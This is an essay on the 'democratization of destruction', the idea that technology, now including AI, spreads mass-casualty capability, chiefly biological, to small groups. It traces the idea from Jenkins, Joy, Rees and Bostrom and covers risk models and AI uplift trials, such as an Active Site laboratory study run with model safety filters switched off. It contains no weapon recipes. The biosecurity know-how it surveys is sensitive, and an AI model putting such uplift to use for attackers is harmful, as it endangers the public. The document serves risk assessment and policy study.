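# "Democratization of destruction": the spread of mass-casualty capability to small groups

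## Where the phrase comes from and what it claims

"Democratization of destruction" is the claim that technology is spreading the ability to cause mass casualties from states to small groups and individuals. "Democratization" here means wider access, as in "cheap cameras democratized film-making". In the twentieth century, killing hundreds of thousands of people took an army or a national weapons programme. Proponents believe this is changing, and most expect it to change first in biology.

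Much of the worry is about dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. Medicine and farming depend on the same biology that a weapon-maker would want, so governments cannot simply ban it. AI came into the argument later. Researchers measure its effect as "uplift", which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with only the internet or other existing tools. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, compared the difference to fixing a washing machine with a tutor at your side instead of a manual. Part of the dispute concerns open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

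The exact phrase was in print by 2011, when Foreign Policy published *Get Ready for the Democratization of Destruction* by the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich. Most of the article is about states, with topics such as Chinese and Iranian missiles, nuclear proliferation and a shrinking Pentagon budget. The phrase appears in a passage on biotechnology, where Krepinevich expected advances, as in computing, to quickly raise the destructive power of small groups. He wrote that this "might be characterized as" the democratization of destruction. His wording suggests he was trying out a label, but he may have heard it elsewhere, so it isn't safe to credit him with coining it.

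Other writers have used similar language for different things. According to Arab News's summary of her book *Power to the People*, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin sees the spread of lethal technology to ordinary people as the latest stage of a very old trend. A contributor to War on the Rocks expects AI to "super-empower" small groups mainly through fairly simple attacks with autonomous weapons, which would matter because they hit chosen targets, not because they kill on a catastrophic scale. That may well be the more likely future, but philosophers and AI companies have taken up the more extreme claim about mass casualties.

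### The idea before 2000

The idea is much older than the phrase. In *High Technology Terrorism and Surrogate War*, a January 1975 paper for the RAND Corporation, Brian Michael Jenkins predicted that governments would lose their monopoly on large-scale violence as smaller groups gained destructive power. He attributed this shift to improving weapons and society's growing dependence on fragile systems. One armed man, for example, could now hold 300 airline passengers hostage at 37,000 feet. Terrorists at the time still relied mostly on submachine guns and dynamite, but Jenkins expected that to change within ten to twenty years.

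Jenkins also raised an objection that remains unresolved in the later literature. He cited estimates that tens of thousands of people already had the skill to build a crude atomic bomb if they could steal the material, and there were easier ways to cause widespread casualties. Terrorists had not used them. Jenkins concluded that something besides technical difficulty was holding them back. The restraint was partly moral and partly practical, because a high body count seldom served a group's aims and could turn people against it.

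On September 11, 2001, al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people. *Living in the Era of Megaterror* (International Herald Tribune, 2012) describes that as the day a small group showed it could kill on a scale previously limited to states. The attack certainly counts against any general rule that terrorists avoid mass killing. It is weaker evidence that destructive tools are spreading, because the hijackers used no new weapon. They exploited civil aviation, the weak point Jenkins had used as his example.

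Fred Iklé, who had been a senior Pentagon official under Ronald Reagan, put biology at the centre of the argument in *The Next Lenin*, a 1997 article in The National Interest. The atomic bomb had come out of a secret military project, but Iklé argued that nobody can classify the biological discoveries that cure diseases and improve harvests. The means of making biological weapons would therefore spread to hospital laboratories, agricultural institutes and ordinary factories. He thought only "an oppressive police state" could be sure of controlling them all.

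Iklé most feared a disciplined revolutionary, a new Lenin, who would use mass-casualty weapons to break a government and take its place. He was less afraid of madmen, and pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released poison gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The sect had a great deal of money and a staff of trained scientists, and experts thought it had the technical ability to kill tens of thousands, but the subway attack killed twelve. Iklé blamed the sect's nihilism, arguing that people who want destruction for its own sake plan carelessly and attract followers who hold many false beliefs. Most later writers have worried about the deranged loner instead, and they need to explain how such a person would be competent enough to carry out a mass-casualty attack.

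### Bill Joy's argument

Bill Joy made the lone individual central to the argument in *Why the future doesn't need us*, a 2000 essay for *Wired*. His essay drew attention partly because Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was plainly no enemy of technology.

Joy argued that older weapons had stayed in the hands of governments because they were hard to make. Nuclear weapons needed closely guarded information and raw materials that were practically unobtainable, and biological and chemical weapons tended to need large-scale programmes. He thought that genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) would not have these limits. Companies were developing them for profit, with no separation between civilian and military uses, and anyone who wanted to misuse them would need only knowledge, not large facilities or rare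 materials. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

Knowledge alone does not make one person as dangerous as a state, because a lone attacker has limited material and time. In this argument, self-replication overcomes those limits. A bomb goes off once, but an engineered organism or a self-copying machine can keep multiplying after its maker creates the first one. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and was familiar with runaway copying there, where the worst it could do was disable a machine or a network. He expected the new technologies to copy themselves out of control in the physical world.

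The essay's most telling line is about Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and badly injured a friend of Joy's: "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist." The molecular biologist Joy imagines has the same will to kill and differs only in what he knows how to make.

Joy rejected defences because he thought a shield strong enough to stop self-replicating threats would be about as dangerous as the threats, and nobody could build one in time. He also argued that nobody could recall the knowledge once it was out, because ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining and anyone can copy them. He instead proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons.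 On his account, the Americans saw that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others could then duplicate them easily, so developing them would put the country in more danger.

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is a less encouraging precedent than Joy made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed it and went on running a very large secret programme. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be harder for commercial technologies than it had been for military ones, and that inspection on the scale he wanted would reduce people's privacy and expose companies' secrets. He also hoped that scientists would police themselves, with something like a Hippocratic oath and a willingness to blow the whistle.

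In a long reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, Xerox's chief scientist John Seely Brown and the researcher Paul Duguid (2001) accused Joy of tunnel vision, by which they meant projecting a technology forward while leaving out what people do in response. Their examples included a physicist's promise in 1940 of nuclear plants the size of a typewriter that would power cars. In 1974, energy experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until protesters, regulators and shoppers got in the way.

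Brown and Duguid made a similar point about self-replication, arguing that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings. A virus that kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs, and human hosts can also organize against it, as they have through health codes, disease reporting and handwashing. Laboratories compete and collaborate so closely that their staff constantly watch one another's work. Brown and Duguid also warned that exaggerating a threat is itself harmful, because frightened societies start to treat civil liberties as a luxury.

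Brown and Duguid's arguments work well against Joy's fear of human extinction, their main target, but much less well against the more modest claim that a few people could kill a million. A disease could kill a million people before burning itself out as they describe, and colleagues cannot monitor someone who works alone. Brown and Duguid themselves granted that a malicious release from a laboratory would be grave.

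Neither side forecast the technology well. Joy thought a breakthrough in molecular assemblers, machines that build things atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years, but it did not come. Brown and Duguid thought computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with a five-year-old's command of language, a view that today's chatbots have made outdated. Later writers kept the part of Joy's essay that dealt with biology.

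### Martin Rees and the bet with Steven Pinker

The British astronomer Martin Rees made the biological case at book length in 2003, in *Our Final Century* (*Our Final Hour* in the United States), where he gave civilization no better than even odds of lasting to 2100. He distinguished bioterror, a deliberate release, from "bioerror", an accident with the same effect. Including error changes the argument because accidents don't depend on people who want to kill, who one can reasonably hope are rare. They require only that enough people handle dangerous organisms for long enough.

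Rees also made a testable prediction on Long Bets, a website for public wagers. He predicted that a single episode of bioterror or bioerror would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, but not those who died of indirect effects. He argued that by 2020, thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He had in mind organized terrorists but also "individual weirdos" with the mentality of people who write computer viruses, and he expected regulation to restrain them about as well as drug laws restrain drug users.

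The psychologist Steven Pinker took the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings to go to charity. Rees (2021) recalled in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article he wrote with Pinker, that he fervently hoped to lose.

Pinker argued that predictions of doom are common and usually wrong because people find a disaster probable once they can picture it, and because pessimists seem serious while optimists seem complacent. He also argued from base rates that an extreme and specific kind of event is unlikely if it has never happened. The only successful bioterror attacks he could list were one by a cult in Oregon, which sickened 751 people and killed none, and the contaminated letters of 2001 in the United States, which killed five. Finally, he argued that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen.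 He added that complicated plots tend to go wrong through mishap, incompetence, defection or surveillance.

Rees replied that rare extremes account for most of the risk, much as one market crash can wipe out years of steady gains. If the damage cascades around the world, a single successful attack is too many. Another objection, which Rees did not raise, is that a base rate is reliable only to the extent that the future resembles the past. Pinker's list comes from decades when few people had the ability to cause mass casualties, and the two sides disagree about whether that is still true.

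COVID-19 then did far more damage than the event Rees had described. He had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise. Rees would therefore win if the virus had escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the Chinese laboratory at the centre of suspicion, and Pinker would win if it had jumped from animals to people. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, so Pinker could have claimed his $400. Instead, the two men agreed at once to wait for clearer evidence, and by June they were warning that the bet might never be settled.

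The evidence they were waiting for had still not arrived by the autumn of 2026. The CIA favours a laboratory leak as the origin of COVID-19, but with low confidence. *The great Covid reckoning* (Parenti, 2026) counts the agency's conclusion as support for the leak theory. Tabarrok calls a leak "plausible, though unproven". Vora (2026), in *Forget about COVID-19's origins*, complained that American leaders were still wasting time and money on a partisan fight over the question.

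A commentator for UnHerd suggested that a proven leak from the Wuhan Institute would be a reason to listen to Rees over Pinker. That may be true on laboratory safety, but a leak would show very little about the democratization of destruction, because the institute is a state laboratory, not a small group. A win for Pinker would not settle much either. If the true chance of such an event were 5 percent a year, which would be an appalling risk, Pinker would still have won a four-year bet about four times in five.

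### From Joy to Bostrom and Amodei

Nick Bostrom brought the language of Joy and Rees into philosophy in 2019, when he wrote that do-it-yourself biology tools might let anyone with basic training in biology kill millions. He gave this as one example of the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

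Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, borrowed Joy's words "a surprising and terrible empowerment" for the title of a section on misuse in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He worries that AI will give ability to people who so far have had only the motive. Joy feared intelligent robots and engineered disease as separate dangers, whereas Amodei's concern in this section is that AI could help someone make the disease. Amodei's version addresses a weakness in Joy's case, because access to knowledge is not much use to a person who cannot apply it, and an AI tutor might teach them how.

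The argument in its present form has four parts:

- **Ability:** many more people than before can make something that kills on a large scale.
- **Motive:** at least a few of them want to. Rees's bioerror is the exception, since an accident needs no motive.
- **Scale of harm:** a single success can kill enormous numbers, usually because the weapon spreads by itself.
- **Weak defence:** police do not stop the attack beforehand, and medicine does not contain it afterwards.

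A critic needs to refute only one of these claims. Pinker mainly disputed the overlap between ability and motive, while Brown and Duguid pointed to defences, which Joy had dismissed in a few paragraphs. Both sides can now cite COVID-19. Rees and Pinker agreed that the world was underprepared for it and that the arrival of vaccines within a year was among the greatest achievements of science.

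## How wide access could make an attack likely

Joy and Rees worried about technologies they could already foresee. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asked what would happen if some future invention were both devastating and easy to use. He compared invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributed to luck rather than careful policy. Once drawn, a black ball could not be put back, because people cannot un-invent things.

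Bostrom illustrates a possible black ball with "easy nukes", an alternative history in which anyone can make an atomic bomb from a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. A real atomic bomb needs material that is very hard and expensive to produce, which helps explain why so few states have one.

The imaginary Szilard wants to keep this secret. Telling other physicists why they should stop publishing would spread the idea, but few would stop without a reason. A government could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would speculate about why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Confiscating the world's glass, metal and batteries would be hopeless. Bostrom expected many cities to be destroyed by nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen. In his optimistic ending, governments keep some order through constant surveillance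 and on-the-spot executions, while in the pessimistic one, societies fall apart until nobody can build a bomb.

### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis turns this story into a general claim about technological progress. In Bostrom's exact version, devastation becomes extremely likely at some level of technology unless people move far enough away from the "semi-anarchic default condition". That is his name for the present world order, which he defined by three features:

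- States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many people act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom called these few the "apocalyptic residual".

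Bostrom defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom chose this threshold rather than extinction because he wanted a level of harm that would justify drastic changes in how people govern the world.

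He called the hypothesis an open question, but added that it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false.

### How ease trades against severity

The democratization of destruction is what Bostrom called a Type-1 vulnerability. This is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. His other types cover states with strong reasons to strike first, small harms that add up across millions of people, and accidents.

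A technology can be a Type-1 vulnerability because it is very easy to use or because it is very deadly. In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people can build one bulky bomb in a year. Terrorists become more dangerous, but most cities probably survive, so this might not qualify as Type-1. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team can spend a year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release. This scenario does qualify, because civilization survives only if every such team fails. Bostrom expected civilization to last only a few years under these conditions, and pointed out that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda had sought biological and nuclear weapons.

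Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of the world's population is about 1.2 billion deaths today. Reaching it would take about 1,200 attacks that each killed a million people, or one attack with an agent that killed billions. Even 1,200 attacks are conceivable if the weapon is easy enough to get and use. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide, and they would not need to coordinate.

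The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, whereas *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) extrapolates from past chemical and biological attacks, in which attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as frequent. Assuming one attack a year, this trend gives a yearly chance of about 0.1 percent for an attack that kills a million or more, and about 0.003 percent for one that kills 1.2 billion. The paper rightly calls the method "naive", because it extrapolates far beyond any attack on record. Still, if deaths rise tenfold while frequency falls only threefold, the largest attacks account for most of the expected deaths, much as Rees argued against Pinker.

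### The arithmetic of many hands

Suppose N people can carry out a mass-casualty attack, each has a chance p of trying in a given year, and each attempt has a chance s of succeeding. One person's chance of a successful attack that year is ps. The chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − ps)^N, which is close to e^(−Nps) when ps is small. The yearly chance of at least one success is therefore about 1 − e^(−Nps).

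The table uses a p of one in a million and an s of 0.1 as illustrative values. Nobody has measured the real ones.

| Able people (N) | Expected successes per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Nobody in this example becomes more violent or more competent. The risk rises only because more people are able to act.

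Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a fuller version with estimates drawn from case studies, interviews and forecasts. It covers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus and start an epidemic. He estimated that about 89,000 people can engineer viruses now and that the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 0.15 percent. If AI let another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates make a virus and also helped them plan an attack, he estimated that, without new safeguards, those figures would rise to about 981,000 people and about 1 percent. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) gave somewhat lower median chances of 0.1 percent now and 0.6 percent with such AI.

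Righetti's 90 percent range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to 13 percent a year, so these figures should be treated as structured guesses. A 1 percent yearly risk would be very serious, since it means a 63 percent chance of at least one such epidemic over a century. But his central estimate for the death toll is 2.5 million, about one five-hundredth of Bostrom's threshold. An attack could therefore be likely and horrific without the world being vulnerable in Bostrom's sense.

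Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, treated severity as a separate factor, multiplying it by the rate of attempts and the success rate. They judged that AI help with planning would probably raise both rates, but they were less sure that it would raise severity, because the physical obstacles remain.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula applies only if attackers act independently of one another, and they may not. Bostrom expected one spectacular attack to give other people the idea. It might also frighten governments into preventing the next one.

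Attackers may also face the same obstacles. Suppose nobody knows whether attempts succeed 20 percent of the time or never, and the two are equally likely. The average s is still 0.1, but with ten million able people the yearly chance of at least one success drops from 63 to 43 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that every attempt fails.

Using the same probability p for everyone ignores differences between people. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of trying this year, the chance that at least one tries is 63 percent. If one of them is certain to try and the other 999,999 never would, the average is the same, but the chance is 100 percent. The average gives little information about such a person, and a survey would almost certainly miss him.

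In the formula, reducing the number of dangerous people reduces the risk in proportion, as long as the risk is small. Bostrom expected a much smaller effect, and suggested that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be, so devastation might take one attacker, a thousand or a million. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number of attackers required is between the residual's new size and its old one.

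### Would the able be willing?

The formula also treats success as unrelated to who is trying. Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that ability and motive may have been negatively correlated until now. Someone with the skill to release a plague probably has a PhD in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill and discipline. If so, people with a high s have tended to have a low p, and multiplying the two averages overstates the risk. Amodei fears that AI will remove this correlation by giving the loner the abilities of a trained virologist.

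The evidence for this negative correlation between skill and willingness to attack is weaker than it seems. Amodei's exceptions are Kaczynski, Aum Shinrikyo and Bruce Ivins, the American biodefence researcher whom investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. All of them had skill, but unskilled people who wanted to do the same would mostly have failed early and left little trace, so we can't tell from the famous cases whether skilled or unskilled people are more willing.

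Righetti, by contrast, gave people with laboratory PhDs in biology the highest yearly chance of trying to make a virus, about 0.3 in a million, against 0.03 in a million for science and engineering graduates and 0.01 in a million for others. Both men could be right, since a biologist may be less inclined to murder but still much more likely to think of using a virus. On Righetti's numbers, AI mostly gives the ability to people who are individually less likely to try, and in his AI scenario the number of able people grows elevenfold while the risk grows about sevenfold.

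Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that people who could use AI this way may not want to. A disease might infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at particular victims, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. Months of careful work may also take more patience than most disturbed people have. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, the defence analyst Al Mauroni asked why such a person wouldn't simply buy a rifle and go to a shopping mall. Pinker has similar reasons for doubting that there are many capable would-be mass killers.

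Amodei called this "very flimsy protection". Motives change, and ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have shown great patience. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over a few years. Mauroni is probably right about what most violent people would choose, which lowers p a great deal, but the argument depends on the few who would choose differently.

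### Biohackers or governments

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which a willing attacker must complete. In their model, power follows a power law, so a few actors are very powerful and many are weak. An actor's chance of completing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. They found that if an attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors were far more numerous.

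Suppose a government programme has a 90 percent chance of success at each step and an amateur has a 10 percent chance. Over five steps, the government succeeds 59 percent of the time and the amateur once in 100,000 attempts, so it would take about 59,000 amateurs to match one government. With only one step, it would take nine. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls. More precisely, then, the fear about AI is that it might remove steps or make them easier.

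Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one matters most. If so, an AI model that is excellent at every step but the hardest may not add much danger. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argued that biology has such a step. A new organism's spread depends mostly on its surroundings, so its maker cannot work out from the design how it will behave in the world. Montague thought predicting this was at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps, which would rule out poorly funded attackers. His argument is theoretical, made without data, and applies to truly new organisms. He also described Sandberg and Nelson as finding that weak actors pose most of the danger, the reverse of their main result.

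Nelson and the former Pentagon official Rebecca Hersman have since complained that AI companies focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". In the passage Mauroni quotes, they warn that this focus leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

### How long would civilization last?

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos did nearly the same calculation over centuries. He let E be the number of people, groups or states able to end technical civilization, and P the yearly chance that each of them does so. The chance that civilization survives y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(EP) years.

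To gauge how large E could become, Sotos counted the people who published scientific papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million names, almost 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He thought a few innovations could raise E to 10,000. At that level, if P were one in ten million, civilization would have a median of 700 years left and a 1 percent chance of ending within about ten. With a million able people, P would have to be one in a billion to give the same median. Sotos offered this as a reason humans see no sign of other civilizations, since only one in 10^24 would remain after 80 times the median lifespan.

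The mathematics is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the inputs. Being able to publish on genetic techniques is far from being able to end civilization, and Sotos granted that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. He also assumed that the technology never fails and held E and P constant. If E grew by 1 percent a year, a median of 600 years would shrink to about 190. Better defences would lower E, but Sotos doubted they would keep up, because people have to develop, manufacture and distribute a remedy before the disease takes hold, and the next attack may need a different one.

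### Is there a trend, and is there a recipe?

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He questioned whether the danger is growing at all. People kept telling him that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking, but he had yet to see a data series that showed it. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person could kill no more people alone than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Sandberg, who had plotted the lethality of weapons through history. Lethality rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the heavier weapons needed big support teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do.

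This is a fair challenge to anyone who says the trend is already visible. It is less of a problem for Bostrom, who argues that a catastrophic technology (a "black ball" drawn from an urn of inventions) could appear without any warning from earlier ones. Someone looking at a smooth record of past weapons would not have foreseen the atomic bomb either.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) asked whether there are "recipes for ruin" that are simple, immensely destructive and nearly impossible to govern. He called the optimistic alternative to the Vulnerable World Hypothesis the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if governments stay as weak as they are now. He saw a range of positions between the two hypotheses.

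Nielsen warned against relying on intuition to judge whether a destructive technology is possible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as "an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagined a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would find the idea absurd. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start a fire that consumed everything in its path.

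Nielsen saw some force in the reassuring argument that if ruin were easy, it would already have happened by chance. But even over billions of years, chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, and people who understand what they are looking for can search much more efficiently. He also pointed out that whether ruin is easy depends on more than physics, since whether something can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. His examples show only that a recipe for ruin is conceivable, and he didn't claim to know whether one is likely.

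### Bostrom's remedies and their dangers

Bostrom considered four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He thought relinquishment, Joy's remedy, was hopeless as a general policy because it would mean stopping invention almost everywhere, but he favoured slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective work. He thought changing people's motives would fail if even one determined attacker remained. The other two options were far stronger preventive policing and far stronger global governance.

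Preventive policing here means catching people while they are still preparing an attack. Bostrom illustrated it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI software checks the recordings in real time and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculated that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world GDP in total. Global governance is also necessary because a single state that refused to police its citizens could be the source of a pandemic that kills billions elsewhere.

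Bostrom doubted that governments could wait for a clear threat before building a surveillance system. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to misuse it the next, while the system would take years to build. He suggested that states could build it early and leave most of it switched off. He also recommended smaller steps, such as background checks for some laboratory staff and closer tracking of key equipment.

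The case for monitoring everyone depends heavily on who is likely to attack. If Montague is right that only well-funded programmes can succeed, intelligence agencies can look for those programmes, and monitoring billions of ordinary people would add little.

Universal surveillance could itself cause a catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledged that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority leave dissenters with nowhere to hide. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival society left to show that an alternative was possible. He called a surveillance system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism", and said that building one is a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. But he discussed these dangers only briefly, because he thought people already knew them well, and he declined to judge whether the benefits outweighed them.

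Hanson objected to that imbalance, and wanted new dangers from strong government to be imagined as thoroughly as Bostrom had imagined new reasons for having it. He also cited the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law", since it is very hard to weigh one extreme and unlikely disaster against another. Bostrom answered that a system planned in calm times, with several independent bodies that could each veto its use, might be less dangerous than one that a frightened government builds in a hurry after an attack. That is plausible for the first few years, but the safeguards would also have to survive every later government.

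## How far AI lowers the skill barrier

Estimates of the danger depend on how many people have the skill to make a biological weapon, and the record before AI suggests that this skill is hard to acquire. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, and in the early 1990s it tried several times to release biological agents in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows, these attempts killed nobody. The gas it used in its subway attack came from a separate chemical programme.

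In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig and several colleagues drew on interviews with jailed members of the sect. They concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible to such groups than biological ones. They also thought the sect's rigid hierarchy had made the weapons work easy to start and fund but had distorted how members carried it out and judged their progress.

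Scholars of these programmes attribute much of the difficulty to tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill and judgment that are hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing. The biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley collected oral histories of the American and Soviet weapons programmes. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she explained that analysts see that the technology is easy to obtain and wrongly conclude that the weapons are easy to make.

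*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives the example of a weapon that a Russian institute designed and a factory in Soviet Kazakhstan had to produce. The factory received samples and extensive instructions but could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside its staff. Adapting the process to local conditions then took another three years, bringing the total to five.

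Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that no one person can hold all the knowledge such a project needs. Some of it is personal, and people may not notice they have it. Some exists only in a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organization arranges its work. A secret group has difficulty building this knowledge because hiding hinders learning. Even the threat of police attention can make a group stop work, move its equipment or destroy its stocks, and she cites Aum Shinrikyo as one example.

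The Soviet case is strong evidence that written instructions are not enough, since even professionals who had samples could not follow them. It is weaker evidence about small groups, which would not need to produce as much as a factory if they had a contagious agent.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers run uplift trials to find out whether AI can supply some of the missing skill. They recruit people of similar ability and randomly assign half to use the internet and half to use the internet plus AI. Both groups attempt the same task, and the researchers compare their results. The internet-only group is essential because a model adds little if it only explains what anyone could find in a textbook. The tasks are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so someone has to judge how well each one represents that work.

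RAND and OpenAI published early trials of attack planning in 2024 and found that AI gave participants no statistically significant advantage, but the models they tested are long out of date.

### Tests on paper

Benchmarks, fixed sets of questions for AI models, gave the first clear sign that models had caught up with specialists. The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported a score of 58 percent for its Claude Mythos 5.1, compared with 22 percent for the average expert. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already scored 57 percent, so the test now does little to distinguish strong models.

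A benchmark measures what a model knows, which may not be what a beginner can get out of it. To test what beginners can do with AI, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of hard biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several leading models from 2025 had an accuracy of over 17 percent, compared with about 5 percent for those without AI. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times as accurate, which is probably a ratio of odds, since 17 is only about three and a half times 5, but the effect is large by either measure.

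Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had tried. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices probably had longer, so this doesn't mean that AI gave the novices an expert's skill. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices didn't always know when to trust the advice. Even when novices felt completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45 percent of the time, and in a laboratory such overconfidence could waste weeks.

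AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem. Both groups received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, a step where AI might have helped. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models also made the result harder to interpret. Refusals were otherwise a minor problem, as about 90 percent of the AI group gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

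### In the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site put 153 people with minimal laboratory experience in a well-equipped laboratory for eight weeks. Half had only the internet. The rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. They all worked alone, without teachers or set procedures, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was harmless, and the graders did not know who had used AI.

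| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main result is in the last row. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The P-value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well by chance about three times in four.

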